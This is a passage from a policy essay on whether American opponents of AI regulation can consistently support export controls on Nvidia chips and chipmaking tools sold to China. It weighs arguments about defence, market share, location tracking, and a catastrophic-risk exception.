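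This argument also requires supporters to assume that the Chinese state can make use of whatever Chinese companies own. The Chinese firms that want Nvidia chips are mostly commercial ones, such as cloud companies, and some have American investors or customers and so have something to lose in an American court. The assumption is plausible, because China's National Intelligence Law of 2017 requires organisations to assist with state intelligence work.

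The argument may also justify restrictions that its supporters don't want. American courts can't easily reach a foreign hacker who downloads an open-weight American model. If that lack of reach justifies restraint before a chip is sold, it seems to justify some restraint before such a model is released. Yet the White House's *America's AI Action Plan* (2025) leaves the choice to release an open model "fundamentally up to the developer". A supporter could reply that an army can do far more damage than a hacker, but the argument would then depend on the size of the harm as well as on jurisdiction, making it more like a catastrophic-risk exception.

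### A few firms make the tools

One argument is that a rule binding a handful of toolmakers burdens far fewer people than one binding every AI developer, and could still hold back a rival's whole chip industry. Dean Ball, who helped draft the Action Plan, made a detailed version of this argument to a House Foreign Affairs subcommittee on November 20, 2025. His written testimony (Ball, 2025, in *Export Control Loopholes*) first describes a success, then explains why the rest of the policy has fallen short.

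The 2019 block on EUV sales to China was a success, and a single Dutch decision was enough to cut the country off. Ball said the block is widely regarded as the most important obstacle to China's making leading-edge chips. He then set aside the controls on AI chips, calling their wisdom a subject of vigorous debate, and turned to "the machines that make the machines".

Ball worried most about immersion deep-ultraviolet machines, almost all of which ASML makes. These machines can make 7-nanometre chips for AI as well as 28-nanometre chips for cars and appliances, which few people object to China having. The Dutch government controls many immersion machines but lets certain Chinese firms buy some, such as the NXT:1980i, to make older chips. Ball testified that buyers then stockpile the machines or move them to more advanced production lines. He added that Huawei's chips and China's high-bandwidth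 memory depend on immersion machines.

Checking buyers more carefully would not easily fix this, because the machine can do either job once it is in the factory. India Weekly reported that early in 2026 the Republican chairmen of two House committees, John Moolenaar and Brian Mast, called for allies to ban sales anywhere in China of any key tool or component that the country cannot make itself. Officials would then not need to know which production line a machine would end up on.

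Ball also described gaps between allied countries' export rules. American rules largely stop the American companies Applied Materials, Lam Research and KLA from selling Chinese firms machines that etch, coat, clean and measure wafers, but Tokyo Electron of Japan may sell machines that do the same work. Ball said that foreign competitors' sales to China had jumped after the American controls. Six weeks before he testified, a House inquiry had found that inconsistent rules let Chinese companies buy nearly $40 billion of advanced tools, according to PYMNTS's *US Lawmakers Sound Alarm Over China's Access to Advanced Chip Tools* (2025). Those purchases were legal, so better policing of smugglers would not have stopped them.

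The remaining gap in the controls was components. A Chinese company that can't buy a finished machine may be able to buy many of its parts and build one. Ball said that American and allied rules allowed sales of some parts even for EUV machines.

He proposed trying diplomacy with allies first. If they didn't close the gaps soon, he wanted the United States to apply the foreign direct product rule to their companies' tools. The MATCH Act also turns to allies first.

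Ball testified that unilateral tool controls give the United States "the worst of both worlds", because American firms lose sales while China buys similar equipment elsewhere. His case for tool controls therefore depends on allied cooperation. The EUV ban is good evidence that such cooperation can work, but in that case Washington had to persuade only one government about one company. Ball's written testimony also warned that chip controls could cause Nvidia and AMD to lose the worldwide base of software developers that helps keep them ahead. He left this warning out of his spoken statement, which he published in *Artifacts of a Busy Week*.

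One of his reasons was commercial. He warned that once China caught up, it would sell heavily subsidised chips around the world to drive American chipmakers out of business. Smith's defence exception covers that worry only if losing those companies would weaken American defence.

Ball's fixes would also broaden the rule. He would add older machines, components and foreign companies, and he asked whether the West should let China gain a foothold even in ordinary chips. He had criticised this pattern ten months earlier in *Diffusion Confusion*, published in his newsletter Hyperdimensional in January 2025. He complained there that "rules beget rules" and that the chip controls had grown by most of a thousand pages in three years without a vote in Congress, which he called just what classical liberals like him warn about. The tool controls would still directly bind far fewer companies than a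 general AI law, but they may not stay as simple as the EUV ban.

### A lead in compute makes light rules affordable

In the same January 2025 essay, Ball reluctantly defended chip controls. He called the 2022 controls either the wisest or the most disastrous decision of the Biden administration, and said he did not know which. But he doubted that the US government had a real choice. American AI companies were already short of chips. If Nvidia had sold a million H100s to China, he argued, the heads of those companies would have said publicly that they could have used those chips to train larger models or charge less, and politicians would not have tolerated the sales for long. China would also keep building its own chip industry whether or not the United States relaxed the controls.

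This reasoning assumes that every chip sold to China leaves one fewer for American companies. That is true in the short run, when factories are full, but over several years Chinese orders could pay for more production. The supply conditions in the January 2026 rule address only the short-run problem.

AI Frontiers' *The Right Way to Sell Chips to China* argues that the number of chips China gets matters as much as their quality. It points out that many of the largest AI supercomputers still ran on H200s, even though Blackwell chips had replaced them as Nvidia's best. Chinese companies had reportedly ordered more than two million H200s, over twice as many as Khawam estimated the January rule would allow. The article argues that having more compute than China supports more research, lets American companies serve more customers, and gives Washington more influence over how people develop and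 use AI.

Supporters also connect export controls to domestic rules. Ex post regulation means waiting for harms to appear before acting, which is safer for a country that is ahead. The Action Plan says the national security risks in the best American models are likely a preview of what adversaries will soon have. If so, a lead gives the government time to study a new danger at home and prepare before a hostile state has the same ability. Without a lead, officials would have less time and might feel pressure to direct the AI companies themselves. James Carter, a principal at the consultancy Navigators Global, argued in a commentary that export controls are about "protecting the lead while you still have one".

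But a lead also leaves time for strict rules. If American developers are a year ahead and a safety test takes two months, they could do the test and still be ten months ahead. So the lead addresses the worry that light rules are reckless, but it also weakens the objection that strict rules would let China win. Deregulatory advocates need some other reason to prefer light rules, such as their doubt that regulators can tell good uses of AI from bad ones in advance.

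### Authoritarian AI threatens liberty

Someone who opposes AI regulation out of concern for liberty may also worry about what the Chinese government would do with better AI. Vice President JD Vance raised this worry at an AI summit in Paris in February 2025. According to CBS News, he accused hostile foreign adversaries of using AI "to rewrite history, surveil users, and censor speech" and promised to protect American chip technology from theft and misuse.

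The argument assumes that AI makes repression cheaper. A police state once needed huge numbers of people to read letters and listen to telephone calls, and a language model can do much of that work. The argument also assumes that withholding chips would noticeably limit this use, which is more doubtful. China censored the internet and built a vast camera network long before it had modern language models, and older or Chinese-made chips can run many surveillance systems. Chip controls would do more to restrict the largest and most capable systems, or how many people a state could closely monitor with them.

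The argument from liberty also depends on whose liberty counts. If the American government's job is to protect Americans, censorship within China gives it little reason to restrict an American company's sales. The case is stronger where Chinese AI products carry censorship to users abroad, or where Beijing uses AI to spy on Americans. Supporters who care about freedom everywhere can cite censorship within China as a reason for controls, but this would give government a broader duty than Smith's duty of defence.

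### Which controls does each argument support?

The arguments from defence, jurisdiction and liberty apply to anything that gives the Chinese state much more compute, so they support controls on both chips and chipmaking tools. The lead argument also supports both, though chips matter sooner. A shipment of H200s adds computing power within months, while a lithography machine adds it over years, as the factory using it makes more chips.

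Ball argued that China can't easily replace certain foreign chipmaking machines. This is less true of AI chips, because Huawei already makes some, so his chokepoint argument supports controls only on chipmaking tools. A member of Congress could accept all of his evidence about lithography and still vote to allow H200 sales to China. Ball said that Sacks, who wanted to sell China older chips, had also recognised the threat that chips made with ASML's machines posed to American firms.

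The International Center for Law & Economics (ICLE) notes that some observers doubt the chip controls but want stricter controls on chipmaking equipment. Sceptics argue that if the most important advances in AI take ten years or more, China will have built its own chip industry, and the main effect of the chip controls may be lost revenue for Nvidia. Equipment controls look better on that timescale because they slow that industry's growth. If the advances come within a few years, chips already in data centres will matter more.

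### The race with China, used twice

Supporters often present chip controls and deregulation as two parts of one plan to beat China. The White House opens the Action Plan by describing a race for global dominance. It argues that whoever has the largest AI ecosystem "will set global AI standards" and gain broad economic and military benefits. It gives American leadership as the reason to free companies from red tape, and later cites competition as a reason to deny adversaries compute.

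In his Paris speech, Vance warned that a new industrial revolution would never happen "if overregulation deters innovators", VOA reported. He also promised to "close pathways to adversaries attaining AI capabilities that threaten all of our people". *Vice President JD Vance Resets the Global AI Agenda*, from R Street, the think tank where Thierer works, welcomed the speech as a vision of permissionless innovation.

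Supporters oppose domestic AI rules because they think the rules reduce American AI capability, and they support chip export controls because they think chip sales increase China's. In both cases, their concern is that the American lead over China will shrink. Both arguments depend on the premise that this lead matters so much for security and prosperity that the government should judge AI policy largely by its effect on the lead.

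People can accept that premise and still oppose the chip controls. Selling chips may also raise A, because it brings American companies revenue and keeps foreign developers using their software. Krishnan, who measured success by market share, could say that he was trying to win the same race. His disagreement with Amodei is then mostly a factual one about whether a sale adds more to A or to C.

The shared premise also doesn't support permissionless innovation in general. It counts against domestic rules that slow American developers down, but it favours any that protect their lead over China. It could easily support a law requiring AI companies to guard their model weights against Chinese spies, even though that law would impose a new requirement before any harm occurred. Someone who thinks people have a right to build and release software without permission needs an argument that would still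 hold if China were not a competitor.

The race argument for chip controls and the race argument against domestic regulation also weaken each other to some extent. If the chip controls work, the American lead grows, and a domestic rule that delays developers by a few weeks becomes less dangerous. Opponents of domestic regulation can answer that nobody knows how large the lead is, or that small delays may compound if AI systems speed up AI research. The second answer relies on AI becoming very powerful very quickly, which many of these opponents have been reluctant to assume.

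## Why do others who oppose AI regulation reject the controls?

Opponents of AI regulation who also reject the chip controls make two arguments. The libertarian one is that if officials can't foresee the uses and harms of AI well enough to regulate it at home, they can't manage the world's trade in chips either. The other, common in the Trump administration and at Nvidia, is that the United States is more likely to beat China by selling it chips, as long as they aren't the best ones.

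Several of the libertarians don't reject the controls entirely. They accept some limits on chip sales to China, and in 2025 they aimed much of their criticism at the diffusion rule, which mainly restricted sales to other countries.

### Restraints on trade fail for the same reasons as restraints at home

In January 2025 DeepSeek released R1, a model that rivalled leading American ones at a lower cost. A House science subcommittee held a hearing about it on April 8, where Thierer (2025), in *Submitted Statement of Adam Thierer*, said he was stunned by how fast China had caught up. Alibaba, Tencent and the start-up Manus had also released strong systems, all in under two months and while American chip controls were in force. He concluded that "traditional containment strategies won't work" and that America's advantage was its freedom to innovate, invest and speak. He gave Congress eight recommendations,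 including embracing open-source AI, attracting foreign engineers and pre-empting state AI laws, but none of them mentioned chip exports.

DeepSeek is weaker evidence against the controls than it looks. The company used H800s, which Nvidia had designed to comply with the first version of the rules, so its success may only show that officials wrote those rules badly. Congress can also remove obstacles at home while keeping chips from China, as the Action Plan proposes. Thierer partly accepts this. In an essay attached to his testimony, he wrote that hardware controls "will still play a role, at least in the short term", by making it harder for Chinese developers to match American investment. He mostly objects to how much Washington expects of the controls.

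Matthew Mittelsteadt, who was a fellow at the libertarian Cato Institute by May 2025, had made a more detailed case for competition over control in September 2024. In Just Security's *Competition, Not Control, is Key to Winning the Global AI Race*, he and Keegan McBride argued that chips were hard enough to control, since smugglers moved them, Nvidia redesigned them and China responded by investing in its own factories. They argued that software would be even harder to control, because a model can cross a border unnoticed and an official may need its source code to tell it from an ordinary program. They wrote that some policymakers had therefore favoured licensing AI development or regulating compute, to contain the technology at its source.

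That should worry deregulatory advocates who support export controls, because a government that wants to stop models from leaving the country has a reason to find out who is building them inside it. But if goods are easier to control than software, the same reasoning favors controlling chips rather than models. Mittelsteadt and McBride would still keep the existing "catch-all" powers over anything that could help someone make nuclear or biological weapons.

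Americans for Tax Reform (ATR), an anti-tax group, goes further. *Trump is (slowly) fixing Biden's mistakes on chips*, which Erwin wrote in July 2025 as the group's director of innovation policy, blamed the controls on "central planners" and urged Trump to "end this unwieldy licensure regime". In another article, which ATR summarised, he argued that the controls had in effect subsidised China's progress, because Beijing responded by putting more than $150 billion into its own industry.

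Some of Erwin's evidence weakens his case against the controls. He thinks smuggling is too expensive to matter much, since an H100 that costs $10,000 to $15,000 in the United States reportedly sells for up to $40,000 in China. But Chinese buyers would be unlikely to pay around three times the American price if Huawei sold something as good. The high price suggests that the controls make Nvidia's chips scarce in China, and it also makes smuggling profitable.

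Neil Chilson, head of AI policy at the Abundance Institute, is much closer to the supporters. He objected that the diffusion rule would have stopped American companies "from trading with friends and allies overseas", according to Reason's *What To Expect Now That Trump Has Scrapped Biden's Crippling AI Regulations*. But he welcomed the guidance issued when Trump scrapped the rule, which advised companies on keeping chips out of Chinese hands. Mittelsteadt was more worried about what would follow, and told the magazine that exporters might face "195 country-specific flavors of AI export controls" if Washington negotiated with each country separately. Advocates of deregulation make the same complaint about fifty sets of state AI laws.

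Supporters can reply that a chip control requires much less foresight than a domestic AI law. A domestic regulator has to predict which of countless uses will do harm, while an official who blocks the sale of a Blackwell chip to China only has to judge that China shouldn't have that much more computing power. This argument works for a rival that the government wants to hold back generally, but less well for Malaysia or Poland, where officials have to guess which of many honest-looking buyers will pass chips on. So Chilson can consistently object to limits on allies and accept limits on China.

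### How one export rule leads to another

Ball's January 2025 essay in Hyperdimensional shows how the rules grew. After the 2023 rules blocked the H800, Chinese companies could still order chips through countries such as Singapore or rent computing power in Southeast Asia. The diffusion rule added another 168 pages to address those routes.

By then the government was managing data centres around the world. Under the diffusion rule, a company in a country with a quota needed a licence for any large order, and four departments would vote on each application, with a tie counting as a refusal. An American cloud company could get general permission to build abroad if it kept at least half of its computing power in the United States, at least three-quarters in the United States and its close allies combined, and no more than 7 percent in any other single country.

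Ball objected that the rule was "probably a backdoor to domestic policymaking". Companies that wanted to run the most advanced private models in foreign data centres would have to meet strict cybersecurity standards, and he expected those to become the standard for American data centres too. He also worried that the rule would give officials a reason to treat a useful discovery as a threat. It assumed that developers would keep training the best models on large clusters of chips, and it would stop working if someone found a way to train them across many small, scattered clusters.

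Events since then have partly proved him right. Trump rescinded the diffusion rule within months, so export rules can shrink as well as grow. But the package before Congress in December 2026 addresses smuggling, rented chips and foreign toolmakers, which were all gaps in earlier controls.

Supporters can answer that rules against evasion always grow, because people keep looking for ways around them. Tax law grows for the same reason, and few people conclude that governments should stop collecting taxes. Whether another hundred pages of rules are worthwhile depends on what they achieve.

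Ball's historical example is harder to answer. In the late eighteenth century, Britain banned the export of textile machinery and the emigration of skilled workers. Samuel Slater had apprenticed under a business partner of Richard Arkwright, the inventor credited with one of the main spinning machines. He emigrated anyway and helped start a textile business in America. Within a few decades, American output matched or surpassed Britain's, and Americans were selling machines to countries that couldn't easily buy British ones. Ball wondered whether Britain would have done better to supply everyone.

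The comparison works better for knowledge than for machines. Slater could carry what he needed in his head, but nobody can memorise an EUV machine, which ASML builds from parts made by many specialised suppliers. One of Ball's readers countered that China kept silk-making secret for a thousand years. Ball doubted that the American position was that strong, because the chip industry changes quickly. He also told a reader of Hyperdimensional that he was sceptical of the safety and military arguments for the rules, and had meant only that the rules seemed politically unavoidable. He is therefore a much less committed supporter of chip controls than his later testimony on chipmaking tools might suggest.

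### Location tracking and the right to compute

The Chip Security Act strengthens the libertarian objection, because it could require location tracking to be built into chips that Americans also buy. One proposed method works without a satellite receiver. A trusted server sends the chip a message, the chip signs its reply with a secret key, and the server times the round trip. No signal can travel faster than light, which covers about 300 kilometres in a millisecond. If the round trip takes 10 milliseconds, the chip can be at most 1,500 kilometres away (300 × 10 ÷ 2). A server in Kuala Lumpur could therefore confirm that a chip was not in Shanghai without learning its exact address.

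Some states have moved to limit government restrictions on computing. Montana passed a "right to compute" law in April 2025. It lets the state restrict the private ownership or lawful use of computing equipment only where the restriction is demonstrably necessary and narrowly tailored to a compelling government interest. American courts apply a similar test to laws that limit fundamental rights.

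The legal conflict is small, since a state can't override a federal export law, but the conflict of principle is larger. Although keeping advanced chips from a hostile army is surely a compelling interest, the House committee's version of the bill would have required tracking technology in advanced chips generally, even those that never left a data centre in Billings. That is hard to call narrow tailoring. The version negotiated for the defence bill is narrower, since it covers chips shipped abroad and lets the Commerce Department choose inventory monitoring instead. Even so, a manufacturer may find it cheaper to put tracking technology in every chip.

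The industry's objections are more practical. O'Bagy, who leads AI policy at the trade group TechNet, warned that location tracking could raise costs for American companies and create new privacy and security problems. She would rather give BIS more money, technical staff and intelligence. A libertarian might see little improvement in that, since it would mean better enforcement of existing licences.

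In June 2025, Sacks unintentionally supplied a good argument for tracking chips while playing down the risk of smuggling. *Trump's AI czar downplays risk AI chip exports could be smuggled* (Alper, 2025) quotes him as saying that AI chips sit in server racks that weigh two tons, and that it is "very easy to basically verify that they're where they're supposed to be". If so, a legal duty to verify it should not be much of a burden. Supporters can add that checking where chips are is an alternative to quotas, because the more confident Washington is that chips sold to Malaysia have stayed there, the less reason it has to limit how many Malaysia buys.

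### Sell older chips and keep the customers

Sacks and Krishnan think selling American chips is often the better way to win the AI race, though they don't object in principle to the government deciding who may buy them. At the same event in June 2025, Sacks complained that Biden's rule had "made diffusion a bad word", and said that if Huawei's chips were everywhere in five years, "that means we lost". AI Frontiers' *In the Race for AI Supremacy, Can Countries Stay Neutral?* compares this view of the race to a contest over oil rather than nuclear weapons. Export controls are less useful to a country that hopes to dominate by selling AI.

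The argument depends heavily on software. Developers program Nvidia's chips through CUDA, a platform Nvidia has developed since 2006, and a vast amount of AI code runs on it. Moving to Huawei's chips means rewriting and retesting much of that code. A Chinese company that can buy Nvidia chips has little reason to switch, so its money helps pay for Nvidia's next chip. Huawei loses the sale and the help of the buyer's engineers, who would have found faults in its software. With fewer customers and worse software, Huawei is less of a threat to Nvidia in countries such as Brazil or Indonesia.

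According to Phenomenal World (2025), Huang personally persuaded Trump to allow H20 sales in 2025 by arguing that America is better off if China depends on US-designed chips. He was still resisting tighter controls in December 2026, in a statement to two House committees (Stanciuc, 2026, *Jensen Huang tells Congress ‘national security must set the boundaries’*). Some policy analysts agree with him for broader reasons. *Overly Stringent Export Controls Chip Away at American AI Leadership* (2025), from the Washington technology think tank ITIF, supports keeping advanced AI from China's military but calls leaving the whole Chinese market "a cure worse than the disease".

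Nvidia can keep customers from Huawei without selling China its best chips, because it only has to offer something better than Huawei does. Selling Blackwell chips as well would win few extra customers but give China much more computing power. In his Senate statement, Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang said that America should get the most advanced chips first, and more of them than any other country. Strict controls on chipmaking tools fit the same strategy, since they also hold Huawei back.

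But the market-share argument sets no fixed limit short of America's newest generation of chips, because Nvidia must offer China better chips as Huawei improves to stay ahead of it. In practice, the limit rose faster than Huawei's chips improved. Trump approved the H20 and, about five months later, the far more powerful H200.

Supporters of the controls reply that Huawei can't make enough chips to meet demand. Suppose Huawei can make 100 chips a year and Chinese companies want 300. If Nvidia sells China 100 chips, Huawei still sells all of its own, and China ends up with 200 instead of 100. Nvidia's sales hurt Huawei only once Huawei can make more chips than it can sell. David Feith wrote for the Hudson Institute in June 2026 that China struggled to produce advanced chips in large quantities and that Nvidia's best were five to eight times as powerful as Huawei's. Huang has said that China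 is "nanoseconds behind" in chipmaking, a claim that McGuire disputed in ChinaTalk's *AI Hardware Net Assessment*. The market-share argument holds only if Huang is roughly right, because there is little point in taking customers from a company that can't meet demand.

Sacks's side can answer that Huawei won't always be short of chips, and that money and experience from customers who can't buy American chips could help it expand. That is plausible, but selling those customers American chips gives China more computing power now in return for a weaker Huawei later, which is a bad trade for anyone who expects the next few years of AI to be decisive.

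The Chinese government may not allow the trade in any case. American terms required H200s to stay inside China, while Beijing told companies to buy Nvidia chips only for their operations abroad, according to AI Central. Beijing can see that dependence on American chips would give Washington leverage over it, and it has more reason to refuse them when American officials openly describe sales as a way to keep China dependent.

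Some supporters of the controls reject market share as the measure of success. Tim Scott told the December hearing that the race was "not simply about market share" but about American leadership and sovereignty, according to the transcript that Hendrix published. If China trained a dangerous military system on Nvidia chips, Nvidia's share of the Chinese market would do little to offset the threat.

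### Free the chips and tighten the tools

In early 2025, Ben Thompson, who writes the technology newsletter Stratechery, went further in treating chips and chipmaking tools differently. He proposed letting Chinese companies buy American chips and have TSMC manufacture their own designs, while tightening controls on the tools. Chinese chip factories would then struggle to get equipment and win customers.

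Thompson also favored sales because of the risk of war over Taiwan, which Beijing claims and where TSMC makes most of the world's advanced chips. If China can't buy those chips, it loses little if a war destroys the factories, while its American rivals lose a great deal. China would have a reason to leave the factories alone if it depended on the chips too. This reason is separate from Sacks's argument, which is mostly about Huawei.

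The economist Noah Smith, in *Scoring the Jensen Dwarkesh debate*, also treats chips and tools as separate questions, but he believes the existing chip controls are working. The two halves of Thompson's plan conflict in one respect. If strict tool controls keep Huawei's output low, Huawei will sell everything it makes, and American chips will add to China's computing power without taking customers from it. More effective tool controls would therefore weaken Thompson's case for using chip sales to deprive Huawei of customers, but not his argument about Taiwan.

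A libertarian could also object that the plan moves government intervention elsewhere without reducing it much. Nvidia would be freer, but Washington would have to put more pressure on Dutch and Japanese companies.

### Where the two objections part

In 2025 both camps opposed the diffusion rule, which made them look more alike than they are, because their reasons differed. Libertarians disliked a worldwide licensing system, while Sacks thought it would push friendly countries towards Huawei. Erwin makes both arguments in one article. He condemns central planning, then praises the approval of H20 sales because those sales keep China reliant on American hardware. But choosing which chips to sell to shape a rival's industry is also a kind of planning.

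The H200 terms show the difference between the two views more clearly. Someone who cares about market share can accept a licence, a cap on volume and a 25 percent payment to the government, as long as the chips reach Chinese customers. To a libertarian, such conditions are much of what was wrong with the controls. The two sides may also disagree about government help for exporters. The Action Plan calls for the government to promote packages of American chips, models and software abroad, which suits the market-share argument, but Thierer dismissed both "industrial policy gimmicks" and containment in his testimony.

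They would also respond differently to new evidence. If evidence showed that Nvidia's sales did nothing to slow Huawei, Sacks would have good reason to support a ban. An objection based on the limits of government would still hold, although Thierer and Erwin, who both argue largely about how to beat China, would have to rely on it more than they do now.

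## Is rivalry with China a catastrophic-risk exception under another name?

Deregulatory advocates have long accepted that the government may act before a harm occurs if the harm would be extreme and irreversible. Those who support chip controls may be relying on this catastrophic-risk exception without saying so. If they are, they need to explain why it doesn't also cover dangerous AI models built in the United States. They may instead be relying on ordinary military rivalry, which wouldn't conflict with their views on domestic rules, but then the exception wouldn't justify the controls.

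### Thierer's conditions

Thierer described the exception in a book, the Mercatus Center's *Permissionless Innovation*. He wrote that at least a light form of precaution might be necessary against "the threat of tangible, immediate, irreversible, catastrophic harm". A table beside that passage adds that the harm should be "highly probable", and pairs each condition with its opposite. This gives a checklist:

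- **Probable:** highly likely, as opposed to highly improbable.
- **Tangible:** physical, as opposed to "psychic".
- **Immediate:** as opposed to distant or on an unclear timeline.
- **Irreversible:** as opposed to something people can reverse or change.
- **Catastrophic:** as opposed to mundane or trivial.

He gives uranium and bazookas as examples of things that governments restrict on these grounds. Even when a harm meets the conditions, he wants officials to weigh costs against benefits and ask whether a rule would work at a reasonable cost. He also cites the law professor Cass Sunstein, who warned against precautions that would "create catastrophic risks of their own".

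In Technology Liberation Front's *How Much Precaution Is Wise* (2019), Thierer applied all five conditions to outright bans. He found permit systems, such as those for aircraft and medicines, "somewhat easier to justify" because they allow some innovation after a delay. He also thought banning all new AI for fear of a "Terminator scenario" would be imprudent. In Technology Liberation Front's *The Precautionary Principle* (2022), he dropped probability from the conditions but wrote that the vast majority of cases still fail the test.

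Thierer accepts restrictions on uranium even though a terrorist nuclear attack is unlikely in any given year. So he presumably doesn't mean literally that the harm must be probable, and would accept restrictions to prevent an unlikely harm if it were severe enough.

The presumption of denial for Blackwell chips is close to a ban, while the case-by-case review of the H200 is more like a permit. But even a complete ban on sales to China would stop much less experimentation than banning the chip everywhere, since American developers could still buy it. A deregulatory advocate could reasonably ask for less proof before accepting the export ban.

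### The official reasons

When BIS introduced the October 2022 controls, it said in the Federal Register that China was using advanced computing to make faster and more accurate military decisions, to run autonomous systems for tasks such as radar and jamming, and to improve the design and testing of nuclear weapons and hypersonic missiles. BIS added that China was using AI tools to track its citizens "without regard for basic human rights". It wrote of "immediate concerns" about China's "demonstrated intent and ability", and cited as evidence organisations already on the Entity List, including four that it had linked in 2015 to supercomputers thought to support nuclear explosive work.

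Hardly any of the published reasons require AI to be unusually dangerous. Governments simulated nuclear explosions on supercomputers long before modern AI, and officials could give much the same reasons for controlling precision machine tools. Brookings' *If superintelligence isn’t imminent, the Trump administration may be right to loosen* (2026) quotes Chris Miller, who wrote *Chip War*, as saying that "the real cause" of the controls was the National Security Council's conclusion that advanced chips would drive progress in AI. If he is right, the people behind the policy were thinking about AI in particular, even though the published reasons would fit almost any dual-use good.

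By January 2025, officials were describing AI itself as a danger. In the diffusion rule, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) warned that AI models could support powerful cyberattacks and make it easier for non-experts to develop weapons of mass destruction. For example, a model trained on data about chemicals or biological sequences could provide protocols to an amateur and help with troubleshooting. BIS also expected large benefits from the same models "in the hands of validated entities operating under secure conditions".

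The White House gave different reasons again in its July 2025 Action Plan. It argued for denying compute to adversaries because compute enables "both economic dynamism and novel military capabilities". It discussed cyberattacks and biological weapons in separate passages on testing models and on biosecurity, but didn't include them among its reasons for chip controls. In the plan's introduction, which the Center for a New American Security reprinted with comments in *Noteworthy* (2025), the White House promised "constant vigilance" against misuse and theft of American technology.

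The Biden administration made the fullest official case for chip controls based on catastrophic risk, and it also wanted more oversight of AI at home. *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier* (2025) treats Biden's executive order on AI safety and his chip controls as two halves of one system for regulating the most capable models, and calls the chip controls the "toothier part". Supporting both halves is consistent. President Trump revoked the order and dropped the diffusion rule, but kept other controls on chips. The puzzle is therefore about his administration and its allies, who mostly defend the controls by citing rivalry with China.

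### Four reasons against the checklist

The official documents contain four main reasons for the controls. The table gives a rough judgement of how well each reason does on Thierer's checklist and whether it depends on AI being exceptionally dangerous.

| Reason | Probable | Tangible | Immediate | Irreversible | Catastrophic | Needs AI to be exceptionally dangerous |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
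| Chinese military use | Use yes, war uncertain | Yes | Use yes, war unclear | In a war | In a major war | No |
| Cyber or biological catastrophe | Disputed | Yes | Cyber yes, biological unclear | Biological yes, cyber partly | Yes | Yes |
| Economic advantage | Yes | No | No | Rarely | No | Only if a lead would be permanent |
| Repression | Yes | Partly | Yes | For its victims | For its victims | No |

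Military use fits Thierer's conditions well if the aim is to keep China's army from getting better computers, because BIS found that this was already happening. But a better-equipped army is not yet a harm in Thierer's sense. Americans are harmed only if China fights or threatens them, and nobody knows how likely that is or how much AI would add to the danger. The case for refusing to arm a rival has never depended on Thierer's conditions, though. Governments refuse to sell jet engines and radar parts to hostile armies even when they haven't shown that a catastrophe is near.

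The military reason is too broad, which is why ITIF would confine it to military buyers. BIS had answered that objection in 2022 by citing "military-civil fusion", China's policy of removing barriers between its civilian and defence industries, which BIS argued makes it harder to tell which purchases will end up in weapons. That is a practical reason for a broad rule, and it would apply to any good that Chinese companies might pass on to the army.

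A cyber or biological catastrophe fits the exception much better. A released pathogen is physical, and nobody can recall it. Damage from cyberattacks is usually easier to repair, but they have become a more immediate danger. In April 2026 Anthropic announced that it was withholding a model called Mythos from general release because of its hacking abilities, which the company said could disable software used by power plants, banks and armed forces. This reason for export controls depends on what AI can do, because a chip helps someone design a virus only if it runs a capable model.

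Yet this is an awkward reason for restricting sales to China. The diffusion rule was written partly out of concern about amateurs and terrorists, who need access to a capable model but not a data centre to train one. They could use an American model, or a Chinese open-weight model already in circulation. The Chinese government also has good reason to fear a pandemic. Chip controls may help somewhat by reducing the number of companies that can build such models, but they don't restrict the companies with the most chips.

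Economic advantage fits the exception least well. Thierer's table explains "tangible" as physical, which a lost market is not, and companies can sometimes win a market back. The exception would apply only if the first country to build superintelligence, meaning AI that far surpasses humans at all intellectual tasks, gained a permanent advantage. According to the Brookings article, roughly this reasoning was behind the later Biden controls. A permanent advantage would make the commercial loss irreversible, but expecting one assumes that AI is unlike any earlier technology.

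Repression in China is happening now. Imprisonment is a tangible harm, although being watched is closer to what Thierer's table calls psychic harm. Repression is an equally good reason to control exports of cameras and telephone-tapping equipment, so the argument does not depend on advanced AI, even if AI makes surveillance cheaper.

For most deregulatory supporters, then, rivalry with China is a separate exception from catastrophic risk, closer to the older one that free traders make for defence. Supporters who rely on it don't have to show that AI is about to cause a disaster, but they also can't cite Thierer's strict conditions as proof that their exception will stay small. It could spread to many other technologies, because almost any useful technology makes a rival somewhat stronger.

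### The inconsistency argument

Some supporters do cite catastrophe, and they face a charge of inconsistency:

1. The government restricts chip sales because chips let a buyer build AI with dangerous capabilities, such as helping an amateur to make a biological weapon.
2. A model has the same capabilities whether a Chinese or an American company builds it.
3. Such a model can do great harm even if its developer means well, because it may malfunction, a thief may copy it or a customer may misuse it.
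4. If the danger is great enough to require permission before a chip sale, it is great enough to require some official review before an American company releases such a model.
5. So anyone who supports chip controls for this reason should support prior review at home.

Someone who worries only about Chinese missiles and radar doesn't accept step 1, so the argument doesn't apply to them. The argument works best against the reasoning in the diffusion rule. If advanced models are beneficial in the hands of "validated entities operating under secure conditions", that raises the question of who validates the entities in San Francisco and checks their security.

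Amodei, who supports chip controls, accepts the conclusion. In June 2026 he endorsed binding tests before release and government power to block unsafe models. The Foundation for American Innovation, which signed the August letter asking for tighter chip controls, has also moved some way from the position that the government should stay out. It responded to Mythos with the article *No to Laissez-Faire on AI, Yes to a Light Touch* (2026). On June 2, 2026 President Trump signed an executive order setting up a 30-day review of new models' cyber capabilities before release. Participation is voluntary and the order disclaims any licensing requirement, so it reflects the worry behind step 4 without imposing a duty on companies.

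Critics of the pairing have made looser versions of this argument. In *Don’t be fooled. The US is regulating AI*, Alanoca and Lévesque (2025) described American policy as "light touch at the surface, iron grip at the core". They argued that Washington mostly leaves applications such as chatbots alone but intervenes heavily in the components beneath them, especially chips, and that this makes a hands-off stance on AI's harms to society hard to justify.

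Alanoca and Lévesque are right that the United States regulates AI, and that rules with titles about supercomputer end uses make it hard to see how much. But the harms they want Washington to address include discrimination and environmental damage. A deregulatory advocate can say that these harms are very different from a nuclear-armed rival's use of AI, and that existing law can deal with discrimination and environmental damage. Alanoca and Lévesque show that supporters of chip controls can't object to all government intervention in AI, but not that a person who accepts controls for defence must accept rules against biased hiring software.

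In *Will the New Export Controls Shake the Foundations of the U.S. AI*, Graylin and Rosenwasser (2026) reject both support for export controls and opposition to AI regulation on practical grounds. They think denying China technology has not kept the United States ahead, and that domestic rules would not make the country fall behind. They would keep American models open to the world and regulate them at home.

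China itself requires companies to pass a security assessment and file their models with the internet regulator before offering generative AI services to the public. Developers had completed this filing for more than 700 large models by the end of 2025, while China's AI industry was growing quickly. This undermines the claim that any review before release would amount to surrender in the rivalry with China. It is weaker evidence of how much a review would hold back American developers, because nobody can observe how fast the Chinese industry would have grown without one, and because the Chinese rules also control political content.

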